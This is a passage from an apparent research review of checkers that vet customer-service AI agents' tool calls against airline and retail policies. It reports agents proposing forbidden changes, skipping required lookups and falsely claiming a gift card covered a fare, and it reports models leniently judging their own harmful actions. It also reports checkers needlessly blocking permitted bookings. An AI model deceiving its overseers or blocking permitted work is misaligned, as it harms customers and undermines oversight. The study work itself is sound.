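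The result also depends on how often the agent violates the policy without a checker. If only 5% of its proposals do and the other numbers stay the same, the checker cuts executed violations from 5 to 0.5 per 100 tasks but lowers success by 3.4 points, because there are fewer violations to repair and more compliant calls to block by mistake. This may partly explain why success fell in *LEANGUARD*. A replay of its runs without a checker found forbidden state-changing calls in at least 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%, so there was little for a checker to improve.

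Real agents can also try again after a call is blocked. If a checker misses 10% of violations at random and the agent proposes the same forbidden call three times, the chance that at least one call gets through is 27%. To recover from a block on a refusal task, the agent only has to give up and explain why, but on an action task it has to find the missing step and complete the change.

A builder can estimate *f* before deployment by applying the rules to old runs. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into code checks, replays runs in which an unguarded agent passed the task and counts the calls each rule would have refused. The worst airline rule, which requires confirmation before a booking, would have refused 5 of 6 calls. Six calls is a very small sample, and some of the refusals may have been right, because an agent can pass a task without asking for confirmation.

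### What a final-state score leaves out

The model's assumption that an executed violation makes the task fail is true of a forbidden cancellation but usually not of a skipped step, which can still leave the final database correct.

The near-miss test of Rabinovich and colleagues counts missing lookups of this kind. It takes its checks from ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns policy text into Python code. A second program searches the conversation for the lookups those checks need, or equivalent ones. For instance, an agent must know that a flight is available before booking it, and either a flight status lookup or a flight search counts because both can show this.

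To test the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, half of them from Claude Sonnet 4 and half from Kimi-K2.5. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found all the near misses and raised no false alarms. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but more than half of its alarms were false. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the quality of the search program, and Rabinovich and colleagues used the better one for their main results. Each model ran 50 airline tasks four times:

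| Agent | Runs with a state-changing call, out of 200 | Share of those runs with a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

Qwen's low near-miss rate is misleading. A failed run can't count as a near miss, so failing more often can lower an agent's rate, and Qwen failed 61% of all its runs. Qwen also made changes in far more runs than the other models, often against the policy. The most common near miss was a flight change made without checking that the new flight was available.

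A checker can reduce skipped lookups much more than it increases task success. Kang and colleagues found that their checker cut the share of state-changing calls made without a required lookup from 14.7% to 4.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on action tasks. The number of these tasks that the agent solved in all four trials rose only from 13 to 15 out of 26.

### Safe and unsafe success

Sah and colleagues combine outcome and procedure in one measure. A run that reaches the correct final state is a safe success if there were no violations along the way and an unsafe success if there was at least one. The two rates add up to the ordinary success rate.

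Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed without a checker, but in 15 of them the agent never asked the customer to confirm, so the safe success rate is 45%. With a checker, 55 of 100 runs succeed and only 2 of them contain a violation, so the safe success rate is 53%. The checker lowers ordinary success by 5 points but raises safe success by 8. An airline that has to follow its own rules would probably prefer the second result.

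The measure's validity depends on which actions count as violations. Sah and colleagues count state-changing calls made before the agent has verified the customer's identity, irreversible actions taken without a summary and explicit confirmation, and invented data or identifiers that don't come from retrieved records. Read literally, the last category would include an order number that the customer typed correctly. By this strict standard, safe success was below 6% in every set-up they tested, with or without a checker. A program assigned the labels, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, cross-checked them. Someone independent of the experiment should label at least a sample of the runs by hand.

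### How much could be chance?

Agents' results vary a lot from one run to the next. Kang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no checker, succeeded in 76%, 66%, 70% and 68% of the same 50 airline tasks over four repetitions. A researcher who ran it once without a checker and once with a useless one could easily see a gain of several points by chance.

A paired task-level bootstrap estimates how much of a gain could be luck. A computer draws 50 times at random from the 50 tasks, putting each task back after drawing it, so some tasks come up more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it takes the difference between the success rates with and without the checker, and the average of these differences is one estimate of the gain. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates is the confidence interval. Reddy and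 colleagues did this 20,000 times for their 12.4-point gain and got an interval of 4.0 to 21.2 points.

Each card stands for a task rather than a single run, because five runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating 250 runs as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow. Keeping both results on one card compares each task with itself, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks.

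Kang and colleagues also apply McNemar's test to whether the agent solves a task in all four trials. The test ignores tasks where the two versions agree. Over three agents, 20 tasks succeeded only with the checker and 5 only without it. If the checker made no difference, each of these 25 results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.3%. However, all three agents were tested on the same 50 tasks, so a task that happens to suit the checker can count up to three times. This makes the evidence somewhat weaker than the 0.3% figure implies. The results for individual agents are less certain. The gain was 12 points for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with intervals of 2 to 24 points and 0 to 26 points respectively.

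Kang and colleagues ran four more trials per task for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the smallest gain. The average success rate over all eight trials was 4 points higher with the checker (interval 0.5 to 7.5). They had chosen this measure in advance, but adding trials after seeing the first results still makes a chance finding more likely. Reddy and colleagues ran a cleaner replication with 15 new runs per task and found a gain of 12.3 points, almost the same as before.

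### Wrong answer keys and unclear tasks

A narrow interval doesn't help if the benchmark marks correct behaviour as wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found errors that limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. If a checker had correctly blocked the certificate, the agent would have lost the point.

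They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file and the answer key accepts only one. They released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, that fixes the answer keys, makes the instructions more specific, and accepts more than one order of steps where the policy allows it.

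The corrections raised GPT-5's score on airline tasks with no safeguards from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. They also changed the measured benefit of the safeguards, which fell from 17.3 points to 3.1 for GPT-5 but rose from 14.0 to 19.7 for Qwen3-Thinking-235B. Errors in the key can therefore make a checker look better or worse than it is.

At least one of the corrections is questionable. A customer claims that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone, and the corrected answer key adds the cancellation. The policy lists four conditions for cancelling, and approval by phone is not one of them. Unless the booking meets one of those conditions, a checker should block the cancellation.

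### Which tasks the researchers choose

Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline policy and used the same 50 tasks to choose the final four checks and to test them. Their replication used new runs but no new tasks, so it can't show whether the checks suit these tasks unusually well. They suggest freezing the checks and trying them on tasks that weren't used to design them.

Selecting tasks because an agent fails them can also exaggerate the benefit of a check. On eight tasks rich in the errors that the checks target, the same experiment gave a gain of 30.0 points instead of 12.4. The larger gain shows how much the checks can help where such errors are common, but it is a poor guide to their effect on the airline's usual mix of tasks. Even a useless checker can appear to help on tasks selected this way. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and a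 researcher keeps only the tasks it failed the first time, it will solve about half of those on the second attempt without any help.

### Labelling a call by its task

Rates of misses and false blocks depend on who decides whether a call was allowed. Kang and colleagues assume that every block on an action task is false. On that assumption, their checker wrongly blocked 95 of the 233 state-changing calls that GPT 5.4 proposed on these tasks. Yet the agent solved 5 of the 26 tasks in all four trials both with the checker and without it. Success should have fallen if all 95 blocks had been serious mistakes, so many of them must have been justified or easy to recover from.

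Kang and colleagues read some of the cases themselves and found both justified and needless blocks. In one case, the customer clearly agreed to the changes and the payment, but the checker rejected the call because the answer was not literally "yes". In another task, the checker blocked calls nine times. It correctly blocked a booking that used two travel certificates where the policy allows one, but it also made some needless demands for disclosures.

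The labels for refusal tasks have a different weakness because there are few calls to label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually declined without proposing a call, so the checker received only four calls. It blocked three, a catch rate of 75% with an interval from 30% to 95%.

A language model can judge each call instead, but it also makes mistakes. *LEANGUARD* used Qwen3.8-27B to read the finished runs and flag calls that seemed to break the policy. The flagged calls included 18 roaming activations for customers who were abroad. These activations were allowed, but the judge had not seen the record of where the phone was.

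## Does a second look by a language model reduce violations?

In PolicyGuard, the most detailed test so far of a language model as a checker, Kang and colleagues found that a second look made agents much more reliable at declining forbidden requests. It helped little on tasks where the agent should make a change, and it hardly raised success outside the airline domain. The agent and checker were the same model in the main experiments, so a difference in knowledge between two models can't explain the gains.

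### How PolicyGuard checks a call

When the agent proposes a state-changing call, the software holds the call and sends a single prompt to the checker. The prompt contains the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far, including earlier tool results. The software shortens any message longer than 1,500 characters. The prompt also includes an instruction to trust only values that a tool result confirms, not values the customer merely states.

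GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists in advance from the policy. It first sorted the tools into those that change records and those that only read them. For each state-changing tool, it then listed the limits and required steps, with a note on how to verify each one. In a final pass, a model compared the lists with the policy and corrected them. The checklist for booking a flight includes these steps:

- get the customer's user ID;
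- search for flights and show the results;
- offer travel insurance and get a yes or no;
- list all the booking details and get an explicit yes.

The checker marks each item as met or not met, but an unmet item doesn't automatically block the call, because the prompt describes the checklist as a guide and the policy as the authority. When the checker does block a call, its message to the agent uses details from the conversation. The software deletes the blocked call from the record the checker reads, so if the agent tries again, the checker judges the new call without a record of the earlier rejection.

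Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklists stated 34 exactly, covered 8 in part and left out one, the rule that a customer can't change cabin after flying part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, and a repeated error gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. Most of these mistakes would needlessly block actions, but the missing rule could let a forbidden change through. The checker can still find that rule in the full policy, but it may miss it.

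### Airline results

The table shows the number of airline tasks that each agent solved in all four trials, with Pass^4 in brackets. "Policy only" is the checker without the checklist.

| Agent and checker | Version | All 50 tasks | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | No checker | 23 (0.46) | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | Policy only | 24 (0.48) | 22 | 2 |
| GPT 5.4 | Policy and checklist | 29 (0.58) | 24 | 5 |
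| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No checker | 36 (0.72) | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Policy only | 37 (0.74) | 23 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Policy and checklist | 39 (0.78) | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No checker | 24 (0.48) | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Policy only | 25 (0.50) | 18 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Policy and checklist | 30 (0.60) | 24 | 6 |

With the full checker, all three agents handled every refusal task correctly in every trial. Across the three agents, 13 refusal tasks succeeded in all four trials only with the checker, and none did so only without it. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, though the agents again shared the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. On action tasks, 7 succeeded in all four trials only with the checker and 5 only without it, a difference that chance easily explains.

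Claude Sonnet 4.6 already declined reliably on 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, so the checker had only one left to fix. It would also have little to fix with newer models that rarely propose forbidden changes.

The checklist seems to matter. The checker with only the policy raised Pass^4 by 2 points for each agent, and adding the checklist raised it by a further 10 points for GPT 5.4 (95% interval 2 to 20), 4 for Claude (−4 to 12) and 10 for Gemini (−2 to 22). Only the GPT 5.4 interval excludes zero.

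Kang and colleagues also had Claude and Gemini write checklists and tested them with a Gemini agent on the action tasks. The agent solved 10 of the 26 tasks in both of two trials with Claude's checklist, 9 with Gemini's and 9 with no checklist. The difference is too small to tell which model writes better checklists.

The checker made Gemini more reliable at refusing but less successful at making permitted changes. Gemini's pass^4 on action tasks stayed the same, but its average success on them fell from at least 48% to 41%. Over all 200 runs, Gemini succeeded 140 times without the checker and 139 times with it. With the checker, all 96 refusal runs succeeded, which leaves 43 successes in 104 action runs. Without it, six refusal tasks had at least one failure, so at most 90 refusal runs and at least 50 action runs succeeded. By the same calculation, Claude's success on action tasks rose slightly,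 from between 65% and 68% to 70%, while the direction of the change for GPT 5.4 is unclear.

Two of Gemini's action tasks show how this happens. Gemini solved both in all four trials without the checker, but with it solved the first in only one trial and the second in only two. The first is the case already described, in which the customer clearly agreed but didn't literally say "yes". In the second, the customer had already turned down travel insurance, but the checker told the agent to offer it again with the price and benefits, which the policy doesn't require. The hand comparison showed the same kind of excess strictness in the checklists.

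**Skipped lookups.** Except with Claude, the checker was much less effective at preventing missing lookups than forbidden changes. On action tasks, the share of executed state-changing calls that lacked a required lookup fell only from 33.8% to 29.1% with GPT 5.4 and from 18.5% to 15.9% with Gemini. The GPT 5.4 checker was instructed to treat a step that never happened as unmet, yet more than a quarter of the calls it let through lacked a lookup by this measure. An agent with a high success rate on refusal tasks may therefore still skip required steps.

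### Retail and telecom results

The gains almost disappear in the other two domains of τ²-Bench, where Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker. Each domain has 114 tasks.

| Domain | No checker | Policy only | Policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 68 (0.596) | 62 (0.544) | 69 (0.605) |
| Telecom | 22 (0.193) | 17 (0.149) | 23 (0.202) |

The full checker added one task in each domain, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. The checker with only the policy lowered overall Pass^4 in both domains. In retail, it raised reliable refusals from six of seven to all seven but cut the number of action tasks solved in every trial from 62 to 55 out of 107. In telecom, that number fell from 14 to 11 out of 26. Giving a capable model the rules and asking it to object to violations can therefore make an agent worse.

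The mix of tasks explains much of the difference between airline and retail. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, and the checker's gains come mostly from those tasks. Only 7 of the 114 retail tasks call for a refusal, and the agent already handled six of them reliably. A real airline whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes should expect an overall gain closer to the retail figure.

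The telecom result is harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues count 88 of the 114 tasks as refusal tasks, but GPT 5.4 solved only 8 of these in all four trials without the checker and 9 with it. Telecom tasks are mostly about repairing a phone service, so the 88 probably include many in which the customer makes the changes and the agent only gives instructions. A checker that examines the agent's state-changing calls can't correct bad instructions.

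### Why the checker needs the conversation

No action run succeeded in the test that hid the conversation. The policy-only checker still received the policy and every earlier tool call and result. It lacked only the messages between the agent and the customer, so it could confirm that a flight was available but not that the customer wanted to book it.

Removing the policy text did less damage. The checker still handled every refusal task correctly, but it blocked 60.1% of proposed changes instead of 44.1%. The full policy may help because it shows when a checklist item doesn't apply, though the stricter verdict in that test may explain part of the difference.

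Kang and colleagues prove that a checker that can't see the conversation can't make up for that by reasoning harder. Suppose two customers ask about the same flight with the same details. One hears the price and says yes, while the other says, "I'll think about it." If the agent tries to book the flight for both, the two calls are identical, so a checker that sees only the call must give the same verdict each time. It will either allow a booking the second customer didn't agree to or block one the first customer did.

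The mathematical version measures how much accuracy the checker loses. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and earlier tool results, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. The checker estimates this probability, and its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 for a compliant call and 0 for a violation. A checker that sees only A has a higher minimum average error than one that sees H as well, and the difference is

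E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This is the variance in p across all the histories that lead to the same call, averaged over calls. A checker that is given only the call must use the same estimate for all of those histories, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of their true probabilities. The remaining error from merging the histories is the mean squared difference between their true probabilities and that average, which is the variance.

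If 80% of identical booking calls follow a clear yes from the user, the best estimate a checker can make from the call alone is a 0.8 probability that the user said yes. The average squared error of that estimate is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A checker that also reads the conversation and recognises every yes has an error of zero. For rules that depend only on the call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, leaving out the conversation adds no error.

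The theorem establishes the minimum information a checker needs, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will use that information well. Gemini had access to the full text of the customer's agreement and still rejected it.

### Does the checker need to be separate from the agent?

The checker in PolicyGuard reads the same policy and conversation as the agent, and in the main experiments it is the same model. Earlier research gave little reason to expect such a check to help much. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

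The self-review test by Kang and colleagues partly fits this, since self-review raised GPT 5.4's Pass^4 by only 4 points, while the separate checker raised it by 12. All of the difference was in refusal tasks. The agent succeeded in every trial on 18 refusal tasks without review, 20 with self-review and 24 with the separate checker. It did so on five action tasks in each version.

Self-review and the separate checker differ in at least two ways. The checker starts with a new prompt used only to judge the call, while the agent reviews the call in the middle of serving the customer. The checker can also stop a call that the agent would otherwise make. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes, but other research suggests that the new prompt matters.

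Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails. Each action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation and, separately, as the model's own earlier output. Models tended to be more lenient when the action appeared as their own. In a test where hidden instructions had led a model to write insecure code, the model was up to five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as its own output. In one case, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 after leaking them itself.

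The leniency also made the ratings less informative. In a coding test, a model rating fixes in a new conversation had a 99% chance of rating a working fix above a broken one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

In a new conversation, telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. A builder can therefore avoid much of the bias without using a different model, by copying the proposed call into a new prompt as PolicyGuard does. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests with prepared examples can miss the bias, since it is strongest when a model judges something it has just produced.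 Their tasks were much shorter than a customer service conversation, so the size of the bias in such conversations is unknown.

The same pattern appears in arithmetic. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. The blind spot is

1 − (success after an error in the model's own answer) / (success after the same error in the user's message)

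A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% after its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often could have corrected the mistake but did not. Tsui traces this to training data that rarely shows a writer correcting an error. Data from reasoning models contains many such corrections, so newer agents trained on it may have a smaller blind spot.

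Tests with planted errors overstate how well a second look works. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A new prompt can't help much if the model doesn't know the right answer.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a small study, also gives reason for caution. It tested reviews on 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for reviewing twice in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the gap between that and the new-session score could easily be chance. Reviewing again in the same session apparently did more harm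 than keeping the old context.

### When is checking easier than doing?

PolicyGuard's checker caught far more than a tenth of the agents' real mistakes. On refusal tasks, the GPT 5.4 checker blocked all 14 state-changing calls that the GPT 5.4 agent proposed, and the Gemini checker blocked 18 of the Gemini agent's 19. The models that proposed these changes nearly always flagged the problem when asked about it directly, so the agents probably made many of these mistakes by failing to apply rules they could interpret correctly.

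Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer an explanation for why checking works better on some tasks than on others. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are correct. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, its accuracy would rise by an estimated 15 percentage points.

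Gains were largest for logic puzzles and mathematics. Checking a finished Sudoku grid against the rules, for example, is much easier than solving the puzzle. Gains were smaller for factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. A ticket cancellation resembles Sudoku more than it does a factual question, because the rules are in the policy and the facts are in the conversation. Lu and colleagues did not test this kind of task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

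They also found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from self-checking. One likely reason is that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An agent built on a reasoning model may likewise have reviewed a tool call before proposing it, so a separate self-review would add less.

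### Smaller checkers and weaker agents

Kang and colleagues replaced the GPT 5.4 checker with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini and kept GPT 5.4 as the agent. The agent solved 26 of the 50 airline tasks in all four trials, compared with 29 with the larger checker and 23 with no checker. It handled 22 of the 24 refusal tasks reliably, so the smaller checker kept most of the benefit on those tasks. But it solved only four action tasks in every trial, one fewer than with no checker. When the smaller checker worked without the checklist, the total fell to 22.

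A checker weaker than its agent can still help because its task is easier. The agent must manage a whole conversation, find the records and choose among many possible actions, while the checker compares one proposed action with a short list of requirements. This suggests that the checker doesn't need to be the best model available, although differences of three tasks are too small to be conclusive.

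The weaker agent gained more from the check. With GPT 5.4-mini as both agent and checker, the number of tasks solved in every trial rose from 10 to 18. Refusal tasks rose from 9 to 16 and action tasks from 1 to 2. This agent made more forbidden proposals than the stronger one, so the checker had more to catch.

Even so, the small agent with its checker did worse than GPT 5.4 without one, which solved 23 tasks. On refusal tasks, the same small checker got better results with the stronger agent (22) than with the small one (16). This may be because a stronger agent responds better to the checker's message, or because it makes errors that are easier to catch. Pairing the small agent with the larger checker would help separate these explanations, but Kang and colleagues did not try it.

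### Mistakes the agent and checker share

If the agent misreads a rule, a checker built on the same model may misread it in the same way. Suppose the checker misses every violation caused by a misreading they share, and 5% of the others. It then misses 14.5% of all violations if shared misreadings cause a tenth of them, and 52.5% if they cause half. In the second case, even catching all the remaining violations would only lower the miss rate to 50%.

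Choosing a different model reduces this risk only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine models then judged other models' answers without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers (51% against 41%).

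Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, including between models from different companies. The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, today's strongest models may share more of their mistakes.

More recent studies find similar overlap in models' errors on specific subjects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority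 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the benchmarks. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, and better models give the right answer more often. Such errors could therefore also explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes. This is less of a problem for the forecasting study because actual events determined the correct answers.

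The evidence supports an airline trying a checker from another company, but not assuming that the two models fail independently. PolicyGuard doesn't show how much a checker from another model family would add, because its only test with different models used GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4-mini, which belong to the same family. A useful experiment would pair GPT 5.4, Claude and Gemini agents with each of the three models as a checker, using the same checklist. If shared mistakes matter, a checker from another company should catch violations that the agent's own model misses.

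The two violating calls that PolicyGuard's checkers missed on refusal tasks suggest a simpler kind of shared error, in which the checker accepts the agent's false claim. In one, the Claude agent falsely claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance covered a $192 fare difference. In the other, the Gemini agent falsely claimed that a flight was available on the requested date. The checkers accepted both claims, although they had instructions to trust only tool results. The booking tools returned errors for both calls, so nothing changed in the database.

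### Checking claims against the record

Researchers have studied this weakness mainly in checkers that judge an agent's run after it ends. Such a checker can't prevent a wrong cancellation, but a checker that reviews a call before it is made has the same problem, because it must also find the evidence and decide whether that evidence supports the agent's claim.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system called Sauron that accepts a claim only after comparing it with its source. An investigating model searches the final records and the log of the agent's actions, then submits each finding with its exact location. A program compares exact values, such as an account balance, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. That call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigating model's reasoning can't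 influence it. A verdict counts only if confirmed claims support it.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron achieved an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet requirements in 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had judged 2,586 requirements. In a smaller test that removed one component at a time, the log of the agent's actions contributed more than the comparison of claims with sources. Removing the log lowered the score by 0.15, while removing the comparison lowered it by 0.03.

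Other checkers missed faults even when they could see the log. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean run. Sauron found 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other checkers with the complete log found 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%. They did especially badly when an agent's action appeared to succeed but had not changed the record, flagging clean runs more often than faulty ones. An airline's checker could make the same mistake if it read that the agent had updated a booking but didn't look at the booking itself.

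Like PolicyGuard, Sauron tended to be strict. It disagreed with the human judges on 65 requirements, and in 48 of these it was the stricter reader. It usually objected over the literal wording or a single part of a requirement that people considered satisfied overall. Better evidence doesn't solve this, because the checker and the people agree on what happened and disagree only on what the rule requires.

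Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how missing evidence affects models' judgments of finished runs. They replaced several actions with one summary action, hid the work of a second agent, or cut out earlier parts of the history. Seven models judged both the full and the reduced versions. Of the verdicts that were right with the full record, 31.0% were lost with summary actions, 30.9% with hidden work and 20.3% with a shortened history. Restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

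Part of this loss is random, because a model can change its verdict on the same evidence. In a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, asking again recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names and order of the actions, without their contents, recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. The details therefore helped much more than asking again did alone.

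More deliberation did not make up for the missing evidence. The more careful methods gave somewhat fewer wrong answers but failed far more often to give a usable one. When models gave a direct verdict on runs with summary actions, 15.8% of their previously right verdicts became wrong and 0.7% were lost because the model gave no usable answer. When they first had to say whether the evidence was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% were lost. With a further round of review, 9.4% became wrong and 39.9% were lost. Sheshanarayana and Goli caution that the comparison is not exact, because each method starts from a different set of right verdicts.

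If the checker gives no verdict before a tool call, that is safer than a wrong verdict only if the software then blocks the call, which may also stop a permitted change. This matters for long conversations, which many agent systems summarise to save space. If the summary reads "the customer discussed cancelling" and omits the customer's reply, the checker can't tell whether the customer agreed. Builders should therefore give the checker confirmations and lookup results word for word, even when the agent works from a summary.

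## When do checks written as code work?

Checks written as code have worked well for a few simple rules about database records, but their results on whole policies are much more mixed. Given the same evidence, a language model can reach different verdicts, while a program that compares a booking date with the clock always reaches the same one. But someone has to translate the policy into code, and the program can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on.

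### From a written rule to a test

In code, the airline's cancellation rule looks roughly like this:

```
function may_cancel(booking, flights, reason, now):
    if any flight in flights has departed:
        return false
    return (now - booking.created_at <= 24 hours
            or the airline cancelled a flight in flights
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or (booking.insurance == "yes"
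                and reason in COVERED_REASONS))
```

The basic economy ticket bought last week meets none of the four conditions, so the function returns false and the software blocks the call.

The booking record contains the purchase time, the cabin and the insurance, and a second lookup gives the status of each flight. The customer's reason is only in the conversation, because the cancellation tool takes nothing but a booking number. This makes no difference for an uninsured ticket. For an insured one, the builder has to choose between three imperfect options:

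- **Accept every insured ticket.** The formal airline rule of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, does this, so it would let an insured customer cancel for any reason. An example plan in the same paper is stricter and accepts only health or weather.
- **Reject every insured ticket that meets no other condition.** This blocks customers who are ill and entitled to cancel.
- **Have a language model read the reason from the conversation.** The verdict then depends on how well the model reads.

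### Four checks written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks for the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. One applies the cancellation rule, one tests changes to bags, one stops the agent from changing the number of passengers, and one blocks any change to a record that the agent hasn't read.

The first test of the checks used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the checks and in 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. It was also more consistent with the checks, solving 26% of tasks in all five trials, compared with 8% without them. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the checks raised the success rate from 30.8% to 43.1%.

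The checks rejected 132 calls across 83 of the 250 runs. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a check fired at least once.

GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four checks. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, so the evidence is weaker than for gpt-4o-mini. Checks rejected something in 43 of the 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as proof that GPT-5.2 still tries to break the policy, but a check can be wrong. Success doubled on the tasks where a check fired, so many of the rejections were probably right, though the agent did worse with the checks on three of those tasks.

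The checks differed greatly in how often their blocks agreed with the benchmark's solutions. Reddy and colleagues also removed checks one at a time from a set of five. They left one of the five, a rule about basic economy tickets, out of the final set of four.

| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
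| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Bag allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy rule | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The cancellation check was right every time, but the bag check was almost always wrong. Success fell only when Reddy and colleagues removed the cancellation check. A developer who looked only at the overall gain would have kept the bag check, and Reddy and colleagues did keep it among their final four checks.

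They conclude that the cancellation check accounts for almost all of the gain. The table supports this only partly. Removing that check lowered success by only 2 points, far less than expected if it produced most of the 12-point gain. Some of the checks may overlap, since an agent that cancels an ineligible booking without reading it breaks two rules at once. Chance probably plays a part too, because removing the passenger check raised success by 4 points even though that check had made nine correct blocks and no false ones.

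### Where code checks add nothing

Reddy and colleagues also looked for the method's limits by testing it on eight retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the checks and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retail tools already enforce many of the rules, so the checks had little to add. A programming error in the checks also blocked calls that the agent had already corrected and that the tool would have accepted.

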